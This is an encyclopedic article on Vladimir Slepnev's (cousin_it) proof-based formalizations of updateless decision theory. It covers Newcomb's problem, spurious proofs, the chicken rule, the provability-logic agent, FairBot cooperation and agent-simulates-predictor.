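# cousin_it (Vladimir Slepnev) on updateless decision theory and AI alignment

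## Who cousin_it is and what the posts try to solve

Vladimir Slepnev, who uses the name cousin_it, writes about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 in prose and program sketches. Slepnev's best-known posts turn it into small programs and logical formulas whose choices readers can work out by proof.

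Slepnev has posted since 2009. The early post *Re-formalizing PD* concerned programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Slepnev says a cold reception for that post would probably have ended the work. The index *Original Research on Less Wrong* (2012) lists eight posts under Slepnev's real name, most on UDT or the logic behind it.

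Much of the thinking took place on a private mailing list called decision-theory-workshop. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) that Yudkowsky's 2009 posts set off discussions on LessWrong, which led to a workshop and then to the list. Muehlhauser said the list produced some of the most interesting work in decision theory anywhere. An earlier version had "advanced" instead of "interesting", and a commenter objected that this was false in many senses. Slepnev wrote *Example decision theory problem* (2011) to show outsiders what the list did, and wondered there whether LessWrong readers could help or whether the members should "keep working as a small clique". One reader replied that even the clique could go weeks without an email. By 2014, a commenter on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI* described the list as dormant.

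On 1 December 2011 Slepnev became a research associate of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to work on the risks of advanced AI. The position was unpaid, as it was for all the institute's associates, according to *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011). Slepnev announced the appointment at the end of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), and added in a comment that he did not want a paid research job while programming covered his bills. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), Muehlhauser, by then MIRI's executive director, counted the halting oracle post among the month's research. A later MIRI team page lists two research associates, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy, but not Slepnev. He later helped run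 the AI Alignment Prize on LessWrong.

The posts are unusually careful about credit. Slepnev opened *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) by claiming priority only for "the specific formalization offered here". He wrote in the same note that it builds on Vladimir Nesov's idea of "ambient control", which builds on Dai's UDT, which builds on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. When Nesov explained in a 2011 comment who had thought of which parts of the halting-oracle model, Slepnev confirmed the account and admitted he had an ongoing worry about seeming to grab priority.

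### From timeless decision theory to a program

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats a decision as the output of a computation that other things in the world may also carry out. A copy of the agent carries it out, and so, in effect, does anyone who predicts the agent well. The agent should therefore choose as though it were setting the output everywhere at once. Yudkowsky did not publish the theory as a paper until 2010. Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) partly because that paper seemed so far off, and combined ideas already circulating on the forum with some new ones.

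In his post, Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must produce an output Y. Every program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and Dai called these effects the computational consequences of the choice. The choice also has logical consequences, because it affects programs that call a different routine S′ that always gives the same output as S. Dai treated the physical universe as another program that contains S. The agent has preferences over how these programs run, and it picks the output with the highest expected utility. Since nobody can work out every logical consequence, Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for them, and listed its construction as an open problem.

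This algorithm is called "updateless" because it never revises its probabilities after an observation. Dai illustrated it with counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov had posed in March 2009. The agent starts with $100, and a fair coin is tossed. On heads, the agent chooses whether to hand over the $100. On tails, a predictor named Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, it can only lose by paying. But judged from before the toss, with an accurate predictor, an agent that pays averages ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = $5,050, while one that refuses keeps $100 either way, so a UDT agent pays. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarizes this attitude as "You're all your copies at once."

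The 2009 version still chose one output at a time. In February 2010, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai changed it to choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote this version out. For every input-output mapping f the algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight that the mathematical intuition gives to that history if the agent implements f. It keeps the best mapping, f\*, and on receiving X it returns f\*(X). LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* has the same definition in words: the best policy as estimated by the agent's prior beliefs. The idea has since travelled some way. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic Decision Theory*, on choices by agents who may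 have duplicates, presents itself as a special case of UDT.

Nesov's ambient control concerns the logical consequences. Suppose the world program calls two routines, agent1() and agent2(), while the agent knows its own code under a third name, agent3(). The world program then contains no visible call to the agent. If the agent can prove that all three routines return the same value, it can still reason about how the world's result depends on its choice. Nesov concluded that the dependence need not be written into the world program, because the agent can infer it. Slepnev replaced the unexplained mathematical intuition with formal proof. His agent searches for proofs about what each action leads to.

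### Newcomb's problem

Most of the posts use one test case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone (action 1) or both boxes (action 2). Before you choose, a predictor puts the million in the closed box only if it predicts action 1.

| | Predictor foresaw action 1 | Predictor foresaw action 2 |
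|---|---|---|
| You take action 1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take action 2 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory favours taking both boxes. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, sums up the theory as choosing the actions that causally promote desirable outcomes. Its formula is U(A) = Σ P(K) u(A, K), where each K is a complete hypothesis about how the things you care about depend on what you do. Here two hypotheses matter, that the closed box is full and that it is empty, and your choice now can't change which is true. If p is the probability that it is full, taking only the closed box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Taking both boxes is a sign that the closed box is empty, but this doesn't affect the calculation because taking both doesn't cause the box to be empty.

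UDT compares policies instead. The predictor ran or modelled your decision procedure, so that procedure's output determines both the prediction and your action. If the predictor never errs, only two outcomes in the table are possible, $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,000 for action 2, so UDT takes only the closed box. The predictor can be far from perfect. If it is right with probability q whichever policy you have, taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking two is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − q), so taking one box is better whenever q exceeds 0.5005.

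Many philosophers accept this arithmetic and still take both boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discussed a variant with transparent boxes, where you can see the contents before you choose. He called taking both the rational choice because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, but he granted that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box leaves with a million. The dispute is over whether to judge a choice by what it adds at the moment of choosing or by how people who choose that way fare. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a kind of compromise by keeping the advice but treating it as cooperation with your past self rather than as a theory of rational decision.

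Slepnev mostly stayed out of this argument. In a comment on the mailing-list post, Slepnev blamed "my insistence on denying the assumptions" for a long failure to understand Newcomb's problem, and recommended working out what assumptions imply before disputing them.

### What "if I did otherwise" could mean

LessWrong's entry on UDT explains that causal decision theory leaves the deciding agent out of its model of the world, so the choice seems to come from nowhere. UDT includes the agent in the model, which creates the difficulty that Slepnev's posts try to solve.

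In the 2010 post the whole world is a program, world(), which calls another program, agent(), and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both, so it has no uncertainty about anything except what it has yet to work out. Its job is to make world() return as high a number as possible. But a deterministic program with no input returns the same value every time. Consider this pair, in the programming language Python:

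```
def agent(): return 2
def world(): return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Here agent() returns 2 and world() returns 5. A reader of the second line can see that the agent chose badly, because returning 1 would have made world() return 1000. In ordinary logic, however, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. Since this agent does not return 1, "if agent() returns 1, then world() returns 1000" is true, but it would also be true with 0 or a million in place of 1000. A logical counterfactual states what would follow if a fixed program returned an output that it does not return, and the "if" of ordinary logic cannot express that.

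A commenter on the 2010 post used the same world() line to show how much damage this can do. Suppose the agent uses a module that assigns probabilities to such sentences, much as in Dai's design, and the module gives 99% to "if agent() returns 1, world() returns 1" and 99% to "if agent() returns 2, world() returns 5". The agent returns 2 to get 5 instead of 1. Both sentences are then true, the first because its premise is false. The module would get a perfect score for truth, even though its probabilities led the agent to miss the 1,000 it would have got by returning 1. A reply concluded that the difference between true and provable statements might be "the heart of decision theory".

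Provability alone is not enough either. A formal system that can trace the execution of agent() proves that agent() does not return 1, and therefore proves every sentence beginning "if agent() returns 1". In the halting-oracle post, Slepnev called these "silly" counterfactuals and gave the example that a different choice would have made Santa appear. The bigger problem, Slepnev wrote, is that we cannot say exactly how a silly counterfactual differs from a serious one.

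The obvious fix is to edit the program, which works when the calls to the agent are easy to see. Replacing agent() in the second line with 1 gives 1,000, and replacing it with 2 gives 5, so 1 is the better choice. But a predictor may run a copy of the agent under another name, or an equivalent program that is written differently. Somebody must then first find every place in the world that depends on the agent. A commenter on the halting-oracle post observed that anyone who can do this has already solved the problem.

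Readers of that post proposed other tests. One was to call a conditional silly if its shortest proof relies on the premise being false. A reply said that people on the list had already considered this, and that a malicious change to the formal system can spoil the test by making some proofs longer than others. Another proposal was to let the agent act at random with a tiny probability, so that no action is impossible. This works only if the agent and its copies make the same random moves together, which is hard to justify for two separate players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

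### The logic that the posts assume

The formal system in the posts is usually Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and induction, which says that if a statement is true of 0, and being true of one number always makes it true of the next, then it is true of every number. Peano arithmetic can also describe programs, because a program is a string of symbols and any such string can be encoded as a number. "This program returns 2" is then a sentence about numbers, and if the program halts, Peano arithmetic can prove what it returns with a proof that follows the run step by step. Proofs are strings too, so "Peano arithmetic proves P" is also a sentence of arithmetic.

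A system is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic contains a contradiction" to Peano arithmetic produces a system that is unsound but, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent. In the halting-oracle post, Slepnev wrote "inconsistent" where the argument supports only "unsound", then corrected it and thanked a reader named Misha.

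An agent that reasons about itself also needs its own source code. A program cannot simply contain a full quotation of itself, since the quotation would have to contain a further quotation, and so on. Quining gets around this. The following line of Python prints itself exactly:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template of the line with a gap in it, and the last command fills the gap with s itself. A longer program can rebuild its own text the same way and then pass it to a proof checker.

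In the Prisoner's Dilemma, quining yields a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It defects if the opponent's code has even one extra space. *AI cooperation in practice* raises the case of two AIs, one of human origin and one extraterrestrial, where matching source code doesn't help. Instead, each program can look for a proof that the other will cooperate. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes the simplest such program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. Two FairBots seem bound to wait for each other forever.

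Löb's theorem resolves this circularity. By the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Here P is the statement "FairBot cooperates with its copy". If P is provable, FairBot's search will find the proof and FairBot will cooperate, which makes P true. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the source code, so it proves "if P is provable, then P", and by Löb's theorem it proves P. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof and cooperates.

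This helps FairBot. But any program that acts on proofs about its own behaviour can make sentences of the form "if this is provable, then it is true" provable, including sentences about actions it would do better to avoid.

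## Agents that choose by searching for proofs

### The 2010 agent

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, agent() looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". It checks every proof up to a fixed length and notes each pair of A and U that it finds. Then it returns the action from the pair with the highest U. Slepnev tried this on Newcomb's problem, with a world program that looks like this in Python:

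```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program returns 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1, and 1,000 if agent() returns 2. Both facts have short proofs that don't depend on what is inside agent(). The agent finds both proofs and returns 1.

Since agent() never returns 2, the sentence about 2 has a false premise, so it would still be true with a billion in place of 1,000. But the agent can't find a proof of the billion version. If it did, a billion would be the highest utility on its list, so it would return 2. The premise would then be true, but world() would return 1,000, so Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. There is also no short proof that agent() does not return 2, because a few more lines would turn it into a proof of the billion version.

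A commenter on the post extended this to smaller errors. Suppose the agent proved both that returning 2 leads to 1,000 and that returning 2 leads to 5. These can't both hold if agent() returns 2, so together they prove that it doesn't, and the billion version follows again. Another reader asked why the agent can't use this argument to prove that it will return 1, and so derive nonsense about 2. It can't because the argument assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. The agent therefore can't prove that its search won't turn up a higher number.

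All this depends on the length limit being high enough to include the natural proofs, which simply follow the world program. world() will return the highest utility on the agent's list, because the agent takes the action that the proved sentence links to that utility. So once the list includes the million, the agent must take one box. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (2012) makes this argument for a similar agent that looks for proofs of "utility at least u" until its time runs out. But if world() ran a very long calculation before paying out the million, an agent with too low a limit would find only the proof about the thousand and would take both boxes. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev called the limit a "magic constant", because nothing in the world program determines how high it should be.

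Some readers of the 2010 post thought that editing the calls to agent() would work just as well. Slepnev admitted that proof search adds little beyond recognising copies under other names, but said he wanted to show that a program with a perfect description of its own code can still consider the consequences of other choices. Another reader worried that two such agents in one world would call each other forever. They don't, because each checks a finite list of proofs and never runs world().

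The method works only for the agent's own choices. Slepnev warned that an agent that reasons about another agent this way "will fail miserably". *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example in which a program has the options High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that the program never returns Med, and therefore that returning Med would lead to 3. A proof-based procedure that considers Med before High will then report that Med is the program's best option. When an agent judges its own options, it acts on its conclusion, so a false claim about the best option would show up as a false theorem. That check is missing here because the program returns Low whatever the procedure concludes.

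### Spurious proofs

A spurious proof is a valid proof of "action a leads to utility u" that holds only because the agent does not take a, or because the proof itself makes the agent act as it says. Benja Fallenstein, later a researcher at MIRI, was the first to see that such proofs threaten UDT. Nesov and a user called orthonormal asked for a formal example, and Slepnev supplied one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else:

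```
def U():
    return 5 if A(Q()) == 1 else 10
```

The program Q produces a proof, which the agent A receives and checks. If the proof is valid and shows that some action a leads to utility u, while any other action leads to at most u, then A returns a. Otherwise A solves the problem in its own way. Q is a separate program because a proof can't contain a complete copy of itself, but it can mention a short program that generates it.

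Let X be the sentence "if A returns 1, U returns 5, and if A returns anything else, U returns at most 5". The second half looks plainly wrong. Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, and hands that proof to A. The argument that A takes the 5 goes like this:

1. Suppose X has a proof. Then Q finds it and passes it to A.
2. A checks the proof, sees that it is valid, and returns 1.
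3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true too, because its premise is false.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. Peano arithmetic can work through steps 1 to 3 from the source code, so it proves "if X is provable, then X".
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves X.
6. Q really does find a proof, and A takes 5 when it could have had 10.

Peano arithmetic hasn't proved anything false here. X is true, but only because A acted on the proof of it.

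In a comment, Nesov wrote that Q is dangerous because it ignores natural proofs and keeps looking for a spurious one, and because A acts on any valid proof it gets. He compared Q to an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and wrote that if you take its answers seriously, "it can argue you into doing anything at all".

The 2010 agent would avoid this failure. It does its own search, keeps every result, and picks the highest utility, so it would find the natural proof that action 2 leads to 10, which A never sees. But Slepnev pointed out that the same failure can happen without a malicious Q. Suppose U runs a long calculation before it returns 10. The natural proof for action 2 must follow the calculation, so it is long, while the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore the calculation and stay short. A designer might reasonably make the search begin with actions that are likely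 to have short proofs, and the agent would then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the agent might make the right choice because of a spurious proof.

Orthonormal asked whether a world program could mislead an agent that does its own proof search, from shortest to longest, and acts on the first suitable proof. Slepnev didn't know. The commenter gRR posted several attempts to construct such a program, and Slepnev questioned the logic of most of them.

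*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes a version of the failure that needs no outside program. The agent considers possible utilities for each action in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. Suppose it considers 0 first for the action worth 10, and that this is provable in Peano arithmetic. If it were provable that the agent takes 5, it would also be provable that it does not take 10, and hence that taking 10 leads to 0. The agent would then record 0 for taking 10, compare it with 5, and take 5. So if it is provable that the agent takes 5, it does take 5, and by Löb's theorem it is provable that it takes 5. The 2010 agent avoids this failure because it doesn't stop at the first utility it can prove for an action.

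Some proof-based agents avoid this weakness. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, compared Slepnev's design with one from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's paper that year on "tiling" agents, which build successors like themselves. Their agent acts only after proving that its action achieves a fixed goal. It makes no claims about actions it doesn't take, so nothing it relies on has a false premise. An agent that accepts any utility above a threshold, say 7, is safe for the same reason. But what Fallenstein called a "meliorizer", which leaves its fallback option only for something provably better, does have the weakness. If the fallback is to take 10, the agent might prove that taking 10 leads to 1 and take 5 instead, which makes the proof's premise that it takes 10 false.

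### The halting-oracle model

Slepnev had already published a design that blocks spurious proofs, three months before the 2012 example. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives both the agent and the world program access to a halting oracle, an imagined device that says whether any program halts. To learn whether a sentence is provable, the agent asks about a program that goes through all possible proofs and stops only if it finds a proof of that sentence. The agent therefore needs no length limit. It uses a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, and chooses in three steps:

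1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, take a at once.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if the agent takes a, the world returns u". If some action has no such u, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Take the action with the highest utility from step 2.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had worked it out in April 2011 for agents without an oracle, phrasing it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". That December, Slepnev sent the mailing list a thought experiment about an oracle, and Nesov saw that the rule gave a much cleaner result with an oracle.

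Slepnev used two lemmas to prove that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The first is that S proves action 1 leads to 1,000,000 and action 2 leads to 1,000. This follows from the world program alone, as it did for the 2010 agent.

The second lemma is that S proves no other utilities for these actions. Suppose S also proved that action 1 leads to 42. The two results for action 1 conflict, so S would prove that the agent does not take action 1. Step 1 would then make the agent take action 1, so S would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. The same argument works for action 2 and for any other number. So if S is sound, step 1 never applies, step 2 finds exactly the utilities 1,000,000 and 1,000, and step 3 chooses action 1.

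A comment on the post shows that, for the action that step 1 checks first, the consistency of S is enough to rule out a proof in S that the agent doesn't take the action. If there were such a proof, S could also prove that it exists and that the agent responds by taking the action. S would then prove both that the agent takes the action and that it doesn't.

S can't prove the second lemma, because it would have to prove its own soundness. A stronger theory, such as standard set theory, can prove that the agent takes one box. The agent can't prove this, so S can't rule out any action. Slepnev wrote that the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

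This makes the model optimal in a precise sense relative to S, because the agent takes an action if S proves that it is the best one. Slepnev said that the result carries over easily to a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents, where S can prove that both make the same choice. The model requires a halting oracle, which nobody can build. Soares and Fallenstein found this forgivable because they wanted to define what it means to choose the best action, not to write a practical program.

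### Objections and alternatives to the chicken rule

In a comment on the halting-oracle post, Nesov first suggested that the rule solved an old problem, because it makes S produce a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including the ones the agent won't take. Nesov later called the construction less interesting than it had seemed. You could get the same theories by replacing the agent with an equivalent program that S can't analyse, though you would still have the old problem of finding every copy of the agent. Nesov left open whether an agent could instead make itself unpredictable to S from the inside, which is roughly what the chicken rule does.

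Benson-Tilsen listed further drawbacks. The agent sabotages its self-knowledge, and it might delete the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also fits poorly with agents that use probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action that has probability 0, but in one proposed framework this may make the action's probability only infinitesimal.

Even so, Benson-Tilsen proved that simple agents that keep the first utility they can prove for each action can't avoid something like the chicken rule. Only one search order guarantees the best result whatever the payoffs are, and it starts with the highest possible utility for every action. This order works just like the chicken rule. If S proved that the agent does not take some action, S would also prove that this action leads to the highest possible utility. The agent would then take that action, or another one falsely proved to lead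 to the same utility, and S would be unsound. Soares and Fallenstein used this order in their version, which tries outcomes from best to worst and has no separate chicken step.

The chicken rule can also lead an agent to misjudge an action. Suppose action 2 pays 5, while action 1 pays 10 unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it pays 0. If Peano arithmetic is sound, it has no such proof for an agent with the chicken rule, so action 1 would pay 10, but the agent can't prove this. "If I take action 1, I get 10" is equivalent to "if it is provable that I don't take action 1, then I don't take it", and by Löb's theorem a proof of this would yield a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1. Peano arithmetic does prove that the agent takes action 1 only if it is provable that the agent doesn't take action 1. Action 1 pays 0 in that case, so the agent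 takes action 2 and gets 5. One might call this problem contrived, since the payoff depends on what is provable as well as on the choice.

In March 2013, a LessWrong user named Karl found a difficulty in a more ordinary setting. The 2011 post doesn't specify the order in which step 1 should check the actions, and Karl had assumed that it didn't matter. The difficulty arises when two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma differ only in this order. Player A first looks for a proof that A does not defect, and player B first looks for a proof that B does not cooperate. Each cooperates with an exact copy of itself, but A fails in step 2 when it plays against B.

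The reason is that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If it were inconsistent, it would prove everything. A would then defect and B would cooperate, giving A the top payoff of 5 and B the lowest, 0. Anything that Peano arithmetic proves must hold in this imagined case too. So the only payoff it could prove for A's defection is 5, and for B's cooperation, 0. But B won't choose to cooperate for 0, so A can't actually get 5 by defecting. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove no payoff for A's defection, and step 2 fails. Slepnev replied that the 2011 post's claim covered only identical players, that UDT is essentially a theory for a single player, and that games between different agents probably need some big new insight.

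In a comment on the 2012 post, the user Dmytry revived the idea that small random errors could make the rule unnecessary. Slepnev raised the usual objection, illustrated by Newcomb's problem, that copies of the agent must make their errors together.

Suppose that the copy inside Newcomb's predictor and the copy that chooses each have a 1% chance of tossing a coin to decide, and that both otherwise take two boxes. If their errors are independent, the predictor's copy takes one box with probability 0.005 whatever the choosing copy does. Taking one box is then worth 0.005 × 1,000,000 = $5,000 on average, and taking both is worth $6,000, so the agent takes both, as causal decision theory would. If the copies share a single coin, taking one box is worth far more, but a designer who links the coins has already told the agent where its copies are. Dmytry objected that any agent in our universe has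 some uncorrelated randomness. Slepnev replied that proof-based agents can cope with a random world, but that randomness alone doesn't get rid of spurious proofs.

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* tests the rule on a more humanlike agent, which pictures a number just before choosing it and at no other time. A brain scan can therefore show that the agent is about to take 5. If it responded to the scan by taking 10, it would have to picture both numbers. That is stranger than simply deciding to take 10, and it isn't obvious that an agent should judge taking 10 by imagining that stranger case.

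Someone reinvented the rule more than a decade later in *Threatening to do the impossible* (2023), which describes an agent that needs no oracle. For each action, the agent goes through proofs in order of length until it finds one that establishes the action's utility. If it finds a proof before that showing that it doesn't take the action, it takes the action immediately. Suppose the shortest proof of an action's utility has length n. Then no proof of length n or less can show that the agent doesn't take that action, because otherwise the agent would take it and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent. A spurious proof that relies on "I don't take this action" therefore comes too late to affect the choice. For extra margin, the agent can search a little further, say to n + 100, for proofs that it doesn't take the action. The design assumes that every action's utility has a proof, since otherwise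 the search might never end.

The 2023 post also includes a joke version for people, in which anyone who concludes that they definitely won't jump into the lake must jump in. Nesov commented that the idea already existed as the chicken rule, and the author added a note saying so. By then, a version of the agent in provability logic that doesn't need the rule also existed.

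## The provability-logic version and the problem of simulating the predictor

### Actions and outcomes as sentences

In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev replaced the programs with sentences of arithmetic. The Alignment Forum's copy has the date August 2017, but other posts were linking to it by November 2014. In this version, an action is a sentence A, which is true if the agent acts and false if it doesn't. An outcome is a sentence O, which is true if the agent gets what it wants. The agent follows the rule

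F(a, o) = □(a → o).

The box means "is provable in Peano arithmetic", so the agent acts if Peano arithmetic proves that acting leads to the good outcome. This rule defines A in terms of itself, so Slepnev looks for a fixed point, a sentence A for which Peano arithmetic proves A ↔ □(A → O). In provability logic, a fixed point exists whenever the variable a appears only inside boxes, and any two fixed points are provably equivalent.

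Slepnev works through four cases, in which ⊤ stands for a sentence that is always true and ⊥ for one that is always false:

- **o = ⊤.** "If A, then ⊤" is provable whatever A is. So A is true, and the agent acts.
- **o = ⊥.** "If A, then ⊥" means "not A", so A is equivalent to □¬A. If Peano arithmetic proved ¬A, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving A, and it would be inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves everything, including ¬A. So A is equivalent to □⊥, "Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction". This is false, and the agent doesn't act.
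- **o = a.** "If A, then A" is provable. So A is true, and O is true with it.
- **o = ¬a.** "If A, then not A" is another way of writing "not A", so A is again equivalent to □⊥. A is false, which makes O true.

The third case can be read as Newcomb's problem, where a means "I take only the closed box" and o means "I get the million". With a perfect predictor, o is true exactly when a is, and the agent takes one box. In the fourth case the predictor rewards taking both boxes, and the agent takes both. The agent gets the good outcome in every case except the second, where no choice could produce it.

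Slepnev called this relation "logical causality". A turns out as if it controlled O, although one truth of arithmetic doesn't cause another. The link exists because A refers to O by its code number, while the formula for O has no input for the agent's choice. Abram Demski, who also works on decision theory, objected in a comment that the name suggested an account of any mathematical supposition, such as "what if π = 3?", and not only of suppositions about one's own actions.

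### More than one action

For larger problems, Slepnev used several action sentences a₁ to aₘ and several outcome sentences o₁ to oₙ. Each way of making the action sentences true or false is a possible choice, and each way of making the outcome sentences true or false is a possible result. The agent ranks the results and then follows three steps:

1. Find every provable sentence of the form "if this choice, then this result". If there are none, make any choice, such as all false.
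2. Take the choice that these sentences link to the highest-ranked result, and break ties by a fixed order.
3. Make each action sentence true or false to match.

With one action and one desired outcome, the steps reduce to a single formula:

F₁(a₁, o₁) = □(a₁ → o₁) ∨ (□(a₁ → ¬o₁) ∧ ¬□(¬a₁ → o₁)).

The agent acts if it can prove that acting leads to the good outcome. It also acts if it can prove that acting leads to the bad outcome but cannot prove that holding back leads to the good one. This second condition follows from step 2, because the bad outcome is then the best result on the list and acting comes first in the fixed order.

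In Slepnev's example with two actions, o₁ = a₁ ∧ ¬a₂, so the agent should make a₁ true and a₂ false. That choice provably leads to o₁, so the agent will pick either it or another choice that provably leads to o₁. But any other choice would make o₁ false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So if Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent chooses correctly.

Fallenstein thought the reformulation more interesting than Slepnev's modest introduction suggested, because it gives clean definitions. A decision theory becomes a set of formulas F in which the action and outcome sentences appear only inside boxes. A decision problem becomes a set of formulas G that state the outcomes in terms of the actions, without that restriction. When the G formulas replace the outcomes in F, the fixed point is what the agent does. The restriction on F but not G matches the earlier programs, in which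 the world may run the agent but the agent can only reason about the world.

Slepnev noticed that the chicken rule had disappeared and couldn't remember why anyone had needed it. Fallenstein guessed that nobody had seen the alternative in 2011, when the agent looked for only one utility per action. Demski pointed out that the new agent still contains a version of the rule. Benson-Tilsen's agent that looks for the highest utility first also contains one.

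Fallenstein also corrected the post's claim that the agent can't prove spurious implications. Suppose the agent can take 5 or 10, and taking 10 comes first in the fixed order. Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent takes 10, since no outcome beats 10 and the agent breaks ties in favor of taking 10. It can then prove that the agent doesn't take 5, which implies that taking 5 would lead to 10. This implication is spurious but harmless. Fallenstein's corrected claim was that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious implications. Slepnev agreed, and the post now says that such implications "can never lead to a suboptimal outcome".

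Slepnev left the short proof as an exercise. As with the 2010 agent, proving both a true implication and a spurious one about the same choice makes every implication about that choice provable, including one that links it to the highest-ranked result. So in step 2 the agent makes a choice that provably leads to the highest-ranked result, and it gets that result if Peano arithmetic is sound.

### Two FairBots

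The same logic describes programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what is provable about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler agents. FairBot, for example, is a modal agent that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

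Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate, in an unpublished draft called *Self-referential algorithms for cooperation in one-shot games*. Barasz and colleagues reproduced the proof with Slepnev's permission and extended it to two FairBots with different source code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". The proof goes like this:

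1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then each of them is provable. So □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves A ∧ B, and both cooperate.

The programs can be written in different programming languages, and can even use different formal systems if these have enough in common. They also don't need unlimited time, since a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) is about such programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem in the same way.

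FairBot needs a proof about what its opponent does, while Slepnev's agent needs a proof about what follows from its own action. Fallenstein observed that, with suitable outcome sentences, Slepnev's agent is also a modal agent.

### Agent simulates predictor

Slepnev limited the guarantee to "fair" deterministic problems, in which every choice provably leads to at least one result. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) wrote that proof-based agents may lack the proofs they need in a world with chance, or in one where Peano arithmetic is too weak, as may well happen if others are searching for proofs about what the agent will do.

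In "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), a form of Newcomb's problem, the predictor searches for such proofs. Slepnev presented the problem, which comes from Gary Drescher, in *Example decision theory problem*. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides instead of running it, while the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor fully. Once the agent has worked out the prediction, it treats the contents of the closed box as independent of its choice, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. A weaker agent that couldn't work out the prediction might have received the $1 million.

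In Slepnev's formal model, the agent checks all proofs up to a length M, and the predictor checks only those up to a much smaller length N. But the predictor has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's formal system is consistent. It can therefore predict the agent without following the agent's long search:

1. The agent has time to trace the predictor's whole run, so it will prove that the closed box holds some amount X.
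2. It will therefore prove that one box leads to X and two boxes lead to X + 1,000.
3. It would take one box only if it also proved that one box leads to something higher. This would conflict with the proof that one box leads to X, and the agent's system would be inconsistent.
4. The axiom rules this out, so the agent takes both boxes.

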